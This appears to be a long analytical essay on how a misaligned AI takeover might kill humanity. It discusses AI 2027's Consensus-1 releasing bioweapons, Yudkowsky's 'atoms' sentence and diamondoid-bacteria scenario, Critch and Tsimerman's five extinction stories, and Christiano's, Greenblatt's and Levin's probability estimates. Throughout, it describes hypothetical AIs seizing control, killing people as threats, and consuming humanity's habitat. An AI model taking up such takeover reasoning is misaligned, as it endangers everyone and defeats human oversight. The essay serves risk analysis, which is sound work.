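In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, everyone dies in a pandemic. By early 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 runs a robot economy that has filled its special economic zones and much of the ocean. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds people "too much of an impediment" and releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms. When it triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

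Consensus-1 kills people with disease to take the land they live on. They are little threat to it by then, since everyone in the story knows that people would lose any fight. This makes the case closest to loss of habitat, although the AI kills people while they still have their habitat instead of taking it and leaving them to starve. Earlier in the story, in 2027, people could probably still have switched the AI off. If it had released the same pathogens then, the victims would have had the same disease, but the AI's reason would have been to remove a threat.

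Consensus-1's robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival. It wants the information in the brains, and nothing in the story suggests that it needs their matter.

People would be likely to die from having their bodies used as material only if self-copying machines converted everything within hours. One kilogram of machines would have to double about 82 times to convert the whole Earth. To finish in twelve hours, the machines would have to double roughly every nine minutes, about as fast as the fastest-growing bacteria known. Energy is a bigger problem. Twelve hours of sunlight, shared across the whole planet, comes to less than a thousandth of a joule per kilogram, or about a millionth of what it takes to warm a kilogram of rock by one degree, so the machines would need another source, such as fusion.

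Converting only what is alive would be much easier. The same sunlight would provide between 5 and 6 megajoules for each kilogram of dry living matter on land, and burning that matter would release more than three times as much. Fast machines that were short of energy would have a particular reason to target living things, which burn, unlike rock. Soares's point about burning the biosphere is strongest in this case.

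### The commenter who cringed

In March 2022, a "bingo card" of bad arguments about AI was going around Twitter. A supporter of Yudkowsky's position complained that such cards never include an explanation of what is wrong with the arguments. On 14 March this supporter posted short answers to all 24 arguments, and later copied them to the Effective Altruism Forum. The third argument was that an AI wouldn't want to kill people. The supporter replied that an AI pursuing almost any goal hard enough would tend to kill potential threats, and that humans are made of atoms it can use as raw materials.

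One commenter on the forum always cringed at the part about raw materials. They agreed that an AI might kill everyone by disrupting food production, or deliberately because people were a threat. But they argued that most other atoms are vastly easier to get, because people can run away or defend themselves.

Someone replied that it makes no difference which atoms are easiest to get, because any atom that isn't serving the AI's goal could be, so the AI will use all of them. This is true of an AI with an unlimited goal, but it is about where the atoms end up, and the commenter was asking what people would die of. The commenter explained that the AI would probably want the atoms in the infrastructure that keeps people alive. People would die when it took those, and it might use their corpses later, in which case both sides are right.

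Another reader said it depends on how fast AI takes off, and had always pictured the remark about atoms in a world where swarms of tiny robots turn Earth into computing material within hours. The commenter called that a good point but thought such speed unlikely, first describing their confidence in it as "low" and later as "fairly but not very" low. When somebody asked why, the commenter admitted not being confident.

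Speed settles much of the disagreement. People can live for a few minutes without air, a few days without water and several weeks without food, and stores would let them last longer. If machines reach every human body within hours, people will still be alive when the machines take them apart, unless the air goes first. If an AI spends a year converting farms and power stations before it collects bodies, almost everyone will already have starved. The time between the loss of the habitat and the collection of the bodies therefore matters more than how easy people are to catch. Running away might work for a while against excavators, but not against machines the size of bacteria.

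According to the third reply, a misaligned AI would want to kill people because they could build a rival and because they use matter and calories that could go to something else. It would also want their food, air, water and sunlight. Its writer saw no point in arguing about which reason would be uppermost in the AI's mind when it killed everyone.

For someone deciding whether to build such an AI, that is a reasonable answer, since evidence against one cause would leave the other two. But people would need different things to survive each cause. They might survive by giving up their weapons and computers if the AI saw them only as a threat, or by living on a small part of their land if it wanted only the land. Neither would help if it wanted their bodies.

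After the discussion, the commenter partly retracted the objection and ranked the causes. The commenter thought the AI would most likely kill people because it saw them as a threat. It was somewhat likely to kill them by using up their resources and environment, and less likely, though still not unlikely, to do so by instantly converting all matter into whatever it found useful. The commenter thought that people who explain the danger usually leave out the loss of resources and environment, and overemphasize instant conversion compared with the threat.

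The commenter gives no argument for putting the threat first, which is the most doubtful part of the ranking. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Are we too confident about unaligned AGI killing off humanity?* points out that people are dangerous only while they control infrastructure and can create more AIs. An AI could remove the danger by taking away both abilities, although the contributor thinks this would be needlessly complicated unless the AI wanted people alive. The same contributor expects the AI to start dismantling Earth at once, "because it's right here", which would kill people even if they posed no threat. If this is right, whether people die would depend on the AI's plans for Earth, and the threat they pose might affect only the timing.

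### What a wrong detail costs

The commenter argued that this wasn't pedantic, because someone who hears a claim that goes against most of what they believe will pick out a detail and check it. If the detail is wrong, they will stop believing the rest, even if the detail makes no practical difference. The commenter also reacted emotionally to people who tell others how they personally will die, and felt that such people had better be sure of their story.

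The forum post *For FAI* shows a real reader making this kind of check. Its writer had some training in materials science, and the missing physics in stories about nanotechnology set off "every crackpot alarm I have". Yet the writer was willing to assume that a smarter-than-human AI would be very hard to control, and objected only to how much attention one possible future was getting. The commenter who cringed also didn't dispute the danger itself.

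Two readers who found a detail off-putting are not much evidence about the public, especially since both were regulars on forums where people enjoy finding faults in arguments. The sentence might persuade ten people for every chemist it puts off, and neither writer offers a way to find out. But the detail seems easy to correct. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, explains in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* what people do to animals without hating them: "we can use their habitats for our own goals". This is almost Yudkowsky's sentence, with habitats in place of atoms. It is nearly as short, and readers can check it by looking at a map of any rainforest.

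Focusing on bodies can also mislead readers about the AI's motive. In a discussion on LessWrong, a reader called mishka criticised a story by Greg C, in *All of Greg C's Comments + Replies*, about a superintelligence that converts everything into computers. To mishka it read like a "power play" between the AI and people. If the AI simply didn't care, mishka suggested, a better example would be one not aimed at "our atoms", such as an unintended change in the composition of the air.

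Greg C answered that the AI was taking all the atoms at once and had no special interest in human ones. He said he had focused on human bodies to make readers feel something, and conceded that he could have described more non-living things being destroyed. He had always thought of the deaths as "collateral damage". He meant to describe indifference, but at least one attentive reader came away with the impression of an attack. The second half of Yudkowsky's sentence can have the same effect. He denies that the AI hates people but then mentions only their atoms, so it is easy to imagine that the AI is targeting people in particular.

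### The longer lists

People who defend the sentence often know that it leaves things out. A list of ten basic reasons for expecting disaster, written in April 2023, quotes it in brackets. According to the list, an AI would want human bodies as resources, and also the food, water, air and sunlight that people need to live. The list also describes people as potential threats, because they could build a rival superintelligence with a completely different plan. It therefore covers all three causes, as Bostrom did in 2014.

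The 2023 list also gives an unusual reason for expecting these dangers. The author imagines choosing at random, weighted by length, from all possible written plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). The author expects that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard include steps to gather resources and remove threats. The plan would then be dangerous whatever the character of the AI following it. But nobody can draw plans at random to check this, and a company would try hard to get a plan that wasn't random. The author replies that current methods of training AI are closer to a random draw than to careful selection.

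When "you are made of atoms" appears in the middle of such a list, "you" seems to mean a person and everything that keeps them alive. This is a generous reading, but it fits how defenders use the line. It also removes most of the objection, because wheat stays in one place and its atoms are easy to get.

When Soares speaks to a general audience, he prefers an example about buildings to the one about atoms. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he says that an AI would want more sunlight and more computers, and would probably transform the world in a way that "leaves no room for us". People would die as ants do when a skyscraper is built over them. The comparison describes only loss of habitat, because the builder wants the site, has no use for dead ants and isn't afraid of live ones.

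The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a less specific forecast, that the AI will most likely consume the whole Earth. This would presumably include human bodies, but the forecast doesn't imply that people would die by being used as material. It would be equally true if everyone starved first, so the commenter on the forum could have accepted it without cringing.

Yudkowsky later described an AI that gets its atoms from the air instead of from people. The scenario appears in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, and a forum post called *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes and examines it. In the scenario, an AI builds artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The bacteria spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer.

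Those four elements make up about 96 per cent of a human body by mass, so the machines are made mostly of the same elements as people. They still take their material from the air, because the atmosphere holds about 15,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies together. The machines hide in people's bodies and attack them there. A simultaneous strike on everyone is most likely meant to prevent resistance, so in this scenario the AI kills people because they are a threat. Yudkowsky offered the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and he didn't withdraw the sentence about atoms. But his own detailed account of how people might die is closer to the forum commenter's ranking than to that sentence.

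### Five ways for everyone to die

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their paper for people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask, "But how?" They sort the possibilities with a decision tree whose first question is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the case is unintentional, like the one with the solar panels. If somebody did, the next question is whether it was a state, another institution, a small group of individuals or an AI. Every possible case fits at least one of these five categories, and a case that fits several goes in the first one it matches.

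The paper illustrates each category with a story. In the story about states, rival countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each response crosses another line, and the drones keep fighting even as the people on both sides die out. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. In the third story, small groups who want humanity gone practise a coordinated attack in simulated worlds, with the help of AI, until they have worked out every flaw.

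Human bodies become raw material only in the fifth story. In it, two AIs take control of the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with help from human allies. They keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building an economy that can run without human workers. Once it can, they begin harvesting "the organic biosphere, including humans, as building materials and fuel" for a new generation of carbon-based AI.

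This is the closest of the five to Yudkowsky's sentence. He left open why an AI would want living matter in particular, and Critch and Tsimerman give a reason, if the new AIs are made of carbon. But a large part of humanity has already died in the war by the time the harvest starts, and the survivors are safe only until the AIs can do without their labour.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote one example for each category and did not estimate how likely any of them is, so four stories out of five does not mean a probability of 80 per cent. They could also have written an unintentional story in which fast machines convert everything. The examples do show that someone can reject the idea of an AI harvesting people and still have reason to worry about many other ways everyone could die. Some of those ways don't fit the three causes well. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written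 for a prize competition, adds intense conflicts between superintelligences that leave Earth uninhabitable. People would lose their habitat in such a war as bystanders, without either side needing to want the habitat or fear the people in it. Some researchers consider conflict between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

The AI in the 2008 chapter is hard to place in the decision tree. It has no goal that concerns people, which suggests the unintentional category. But it would know that taking people apart kills them, so the deaths would not be accidental in the ordinary sense, and Critch and Tsimerman count the harvest in their fifth story as intentional. Yudkowsky's denial that the AI hates people rules out one motive for killing but leaves open whether the killing is deliberate.

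### The sentence in 2008 and the sentence on its own

The forum commenter's objection hardly applies to the sentence in its original paragraph, where the AI rearranges all matter too fast for anyone to flee or fight. The AI doesn't need to choose between the atoms in a person and the atoms in a rock because it takes both, so the use of bodies as material is a plausible cause of death. People might suffocate a few minutes earlier if the AI took the air first, but it would be pedantic to object on that ground.

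The reader who replied about speed had this setting in mind. The commenter understandably missed it, because the answer to the bingo card had left it out, as people who quote the line usually do. The objection is correct for an AI that builds with mines, factories and power plants. Such an AI would take the land and the energy first, and people would die from losing them or from being in the way.

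The word "can" keeps the sentence from being false about how people die, even when it is quoted alone. But it sounds like a cause of death because it explains why an AI without hatred would kill anyone. Anyone who uses it to describe a slower takeover presents the least likely of the three causes as the main one.

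## How much an AI would gain by killing people

The argument about opportunity cost may be right and still not settle whether an AI would kill people, because the gain is so small that the slightest reason to keep them alive could outweigh it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had led work at OpenAI on getting models to do what people intend, made this objection in a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us*.

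### A hundred dollars a year

Christiano guessed that an AI could get between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more by killing people than by sparing them. His guess covers much more than the matter in human bodies. An AI building as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, so keeping Earth livable would slow it down, probably by closer to a month than a year. He called the energy from burning the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

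He also converted a trillionth into money. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 a year across all of humanity. He argued that most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with interests anywhere near as varied could keep humanity alive with a negligible share of its resources.

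Christiano said that even a slight preference for or against keeping people alive would outweigh the gain in resources, so an AI with a tiny dislike of people could kill them. He thought that a takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world, was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

He thought an AI might kill people for resources out of complete indifference, but he considered other causes more likely. He put war between AIs first. Moving a few days faster would gain AIs as a group almost nothing, but it could win one of them a much larger share, so an AI at war might seize resources that it would otherwise leave to people. Weak AIs might also kill many people while taking over, either by carrying out threats or because they had no other way to make people harmless. An AI might also have motives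 besides getting as many resources as possible. It might want Earth in particular as a data centre, be too impatient to wait, or dislike people.

Christiano thinks Soares's worry that people would build a rival applies mainly to a weak AI. He thinks a very powerful one could bring the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that running several superintelligent police for every person would take little energy compared with what human bodies use.

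### No regard and slight regard

Soares confirmed that he hadn't thought much about these questions. His post was only about an indifferent AI, and he added a sentence at the top saying so after commenters kept raising the possibility of slight regard. The two men don't really disagree about an indifferent AI, since Christiano never denies that an AI with w at exactly zero would kill people if it gained anything by doing so.

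Soares also says that making a very capable AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which is giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Part of the difficulty is getting it to care about exactly the right thing. People who set out to preserve nature might well change it, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about something like humanity might likewise build an improved copy and dispose of the original, which Soares counts as killing people. In a related exchange with Christiano, he imagined an AI that uses a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers survive.

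Christiano thought this made caring sound much more fragile than it is. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else, and one doesn't need to understand people precisely to avoid murdering them. He also pointed out that humans, the only example available, spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. He saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people and warp them in some direction instead of killing them.

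Humans are a sample of only one species, and they kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. But they get a lot of food from those animals, and Christiano's argument requires only that an AI not kill for an insignificant gain, which is a much lower standard than most people would want.

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault and the $77 is about the same question. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he adds that if Arnault spent $77 on each of many things chosen at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. The fact that an act uses few resources is therefore no reason to expect it. But this counts against the idea that an AI would care slightly about people only if a wish to keep people alive is no more likely than any other wish it might have. People build the AIs and write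 much of what they learn from, so what an AI wants could well involve people. It is harder to say whether it would want them alive.

### Whether it is misleading to predict that everyone dies

One commenter who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's argument suggested that Soares might be misleading people, a more serious charge than a gap in his reasoning. The commenter wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that death was nearly certain. If a speaker knows this is false, the commenter argued, the claim is "deceptive rhetoric" that frightens people into worrying more about AI. The commenter compared it to a climate activist falsely saying that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

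Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he expected people to live on in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He thought it plausible that an AI would save scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens. He saw no need to mention this each time he said humanity would die, since most people believe in an afterlife but don't bring it up when they warn their friends about lethal dangers.

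This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, because Soares believes what he says, but a weaker one to the charge of carelessness. He had just said that he hadn't thought in depth about whether an AI would spare people, and the commenter's point was that speakers should check a claim with extra care when it is persuasive. A listener who hears that an indifferent AI would kill everyone may also take this to mean that every misaligned AI would.

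### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated probabilities for this question in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, the AI safety non-profit where he works. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. Nobody has observed a takeover, so all his probabilities are personal judgements. They are for what would happen if an AI took over, not for how likely a takeover is.

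If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the probability of extinction at about 25 per cent. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone very different. If it scans their brains and runs them on a computer, he counts only those who would object on reflection as dead.

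He considers three ways people could die. After a takeover, AIs would build more mines, factories, power plants and computers, and this industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product. AIs might also want to kill people or alter them drastically. Finally, the takeover itself could kill people, if killing helps the AIs win or keep power.

| Cause | Many people die | Everyone dies | Would slight regard prevent it? |
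|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | Usually |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | No |
| The takeover itself | No probability given; on average it kills 25% of people | 5% | No |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone. The extinction column adds up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. That adds roughly 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. This is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half will die.

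Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends on whether AIs would care even slightly about people. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so a small motive would keep people alive in about 70 per cent of takeovers. Two other possibilities improve the odds of survival slightly: a 30 per cent chance that AIs would have a much larger motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive, and the chance that they would not want to expand quickly. He concludes that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people in about 25 per cent of takeovers.

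Slight regard for people would do little to stop an AI from killing them for the other reasons, because it could lose far more by sparing them. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over is 91 per cent if it kills most people and 90 per cent if it doesn't. Sparing them would then mean an expected loss of 1 per cent of everything it hopes to gain, which is ten million times Christiano's upper guess of one part in a billion. Slight regard also wouldn't stop an AI that actively wants people dead or very different from how they are now. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely. AIs might pick them up because people are so prominent in their training, but he expects that on reflection they would want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive.

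On LessWrong, readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questioned the low figure for the takeover itself. Greenblatt had found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. One reader objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that killing can also be bad strategy. In AI 2027, he said, killing people at the end barely improves the AI's prospects, and killing them earlier would have provoked a stronger response when the AI could simply have kept gathering power. Another reader feared that an AI would start a nuclear war and rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of people, and the reader conceded that their information about nuclear winter was probably out of date.

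### A month out of ten billion years

Greenblatt is optimistic about an AI's industrial expansion because he thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on, even if the oceans boiled. Leaving Earth intact and doing more of the building in space should delay the expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

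A delay costs the AI the galaxies that move out of its reach in the meantime. Suppose, as a round figure, that it would lose everything it could have reached at a steady rate over ten billion years. A month is a twelfth of a year, so a month's delay costs it

1/12 ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

or about 10⁻¹¹ of the total. A delay of three years costs 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both are below the one part in a billion that Greenblatt gives as an upper limit, and a month would stay below it even if the galaxies disappeared ten times as fast.

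After the delay, people would need very little energy. Yudkowsky, who does not expect an AI to spare them, puts the power needed to run every human body at 800 gigawatts. The Sun produces nearly 500 trillion times as much. Growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it, but even with that waste, people would need only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

### A share or a price

A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought it was a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources. Suppose someone values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cared a little about people might always choose another galaxy over them, however many galaxies it already had.

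A tiny share can also be an enormous amount. If the AI could reach ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, it would lose about 8 billion stars by delaying a month, roughly one for every person alive. Another reader estimated that the matter needed to support one person could do as much computing in one second as all existing computers would do in 3 billion years.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would set aside a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people even after it learned how rich it was. He said humans often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He accepted that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would not, because it would have no reason to favour the beings already using the matter. The reader who had raised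 the objection thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would be so insensitive to quantity.

How long an AI would wait to spare people depends heavily on how it values them. A commenter on the Redwood Research page imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, more than it would gain from the solar system, so the commenter expects it to slow its expansion and spare them. But it could gain 8 billion points from only 8 million stars, so if delay lost it 8 billion stars a month, it would wait about 40 minutes. An AI that reserved a billionth of its resources for people would wait for years.

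In the inequality, w is a fixed amount for the first of these AIs and a share of its wealth for the second. A fixed amount protects people less the richer the AI expects to become. Christiano's comparison with $100 a year assumes that w is a share. People do value many things that way, but they have never had to give up anything as large as 8 billion stars to keep a nature reserve.

### How likely slight regard is

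AIs might spare people for their own reasons or because somebody else would reward them for it. An AI might later meet aliens who would give it something in return for living humans. Greenblatt also takes seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other's reasoning. For example, a civilization that kept control of its AIs might do something for an AI elsewhere that had spared its makers. Soares said one version of this idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to look at it closely.

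Even a generous buyer might not want living people. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that an AI could store scans of everybody's brains and offer them to more kinds of buyers, including some who were merely curious. Greenblatt thinks a buyer who cared about people would usually care about what those people wanted, but the reader suspected that very advanced beings might look after humans as vaguely as humans look after trees.

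The commenter with the points and stars put the chance that an AI would care about people even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. This included about 1 per cent for AIs that care about people because of their training, 1 per cent for acausal trade with humans who had succeeded elsewhere, and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens. The figure for training is so low because, in the commenter's view, an AI would care about actual people only if its makers had done most things right, and then it would probably not have taken over. If alignment half worked, the commenter expected something more like crude simulations of people praising the AI all day.

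Greenblatt thinks less has to go right. In his view, AIs are reasonably likely to have a small preference for respecting what existing beings want, even if companies make no serious effort beyond what is commercially useful. His reason is that humans have such a preference although nobody designed them to. Critics answer that this generalizes from one example. The objection is sound, but one example is also not enough to show that such a preference is rare, which is a reason to doubt estimates as low as 1 per cent.

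His conclusion depends heavily on this estimate. If the figure were 12 per cent instead of 85, AIs would have slight regard for people, and that regard would be enough to spare them, in about 10 per cent of takeovers instead of 70. Industrial expansion could kill most people in nearly all the others. Greenblatt became less optimistic during the discussion. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. He also thought there was only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people, so his optimism now rests largely on trade.

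### When a small delay is expensive

The calculation with ten billion years assumes a patient AI. Greenblatt says that slight regard for people might not be enough if a month's delay reduced the AI's gain by much more than one part in a million. A month's delay would reduce the gain by about that much for an AI that valued something half as much if it came 58,000 years later, which is extraordinarily patient by human standards. If an AI discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, as an investor might, a month's delay would reduce its gain by about a twelfth of 1 per cent, a hundred million times as much as in the calculation above. But impatience would also give an AI less reason to undertake a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

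Competition can have the same effect even on patient AIs. Suppose two equally strong AIs are each doubling their industry every month. If one stops for two days to move people to safety, its rival ends up almost 5 per cent larger. If it stops for a month, its rival ends up twice as large, and its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. An AI with only a slight wish to save people would not accept that large a loss. The two could agree to stop together, and each would lose very little, so the danger comes from AIs that cannot make or enforce such an agreement.

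Soares thinks one AI could get a decisive lead more easily than Christiano thinks, so he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. If Soares is right, people would avoid what Christiano considers the most likely cause of their deaths. An AI with no rivals is also in the best position to wait. Yudkowsky's assumption in 2008 that the AI would be "unopposed" makes it more credible that the AI could kill everyone, but it also means the AI would lose less by sparing them. His conclusion therefore depends even more on the AI not caring about people at all.

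An AI could also care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of things that need very few resources, matter very little to them and are unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that AIs carrying out a vast industrial project would fail to act for this reason.

### Levin's divided forecast

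Greenblatt gives considerable weight to outcomes in which some people die and many survive. John Clark Levin, who responded to him in 2026, expects either relatively few deaths or almost complete extermination. He gives a 29 per cent chance to extinction or a tiny remnant of humanity living as if in a zoo, 8 per cent to a superintelligence that kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to one that kills fewer than 1 per cent. Like Greenblatt's estimates, these are personal judgements, but Levin's are not conditional on a takeover.

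Levin thinks that people would not passively let industry kill them. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight, and either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care just enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to stop its factories from killing them afterwards. He also expects defences to hold for a time and then fail together, as hospitals do when a pandemic overwhelms them.

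He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak for deaths from industrial expansion, because passengers are all in the same crash, while people live all over the planet. A disaster spread over a large area can leave many survivors, as the Black Death did when it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. The airliner comparison fits deliberate killing better, because an AI that feared people would, unlike a plague, look for survivors.

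Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate how many galaxies it would lose through a month's delay. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually become confused or slipped into a malicious character, and that a more powerful AI might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. If so, an AI having almost nothing to gain from killing people would protect them less than Christiano and Greenblatt suppose.

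If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, but it follows if half of humanity dies in the 8 per cent group and only the two deadlier groups count as takeovers, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 0.89. That calculation assumes that no AI takes over and leaves nearly everyone alive, which is the outcome that slight regard is supposed to make possible. If 10 of the other 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, the figure would fall to about 70 per cent.
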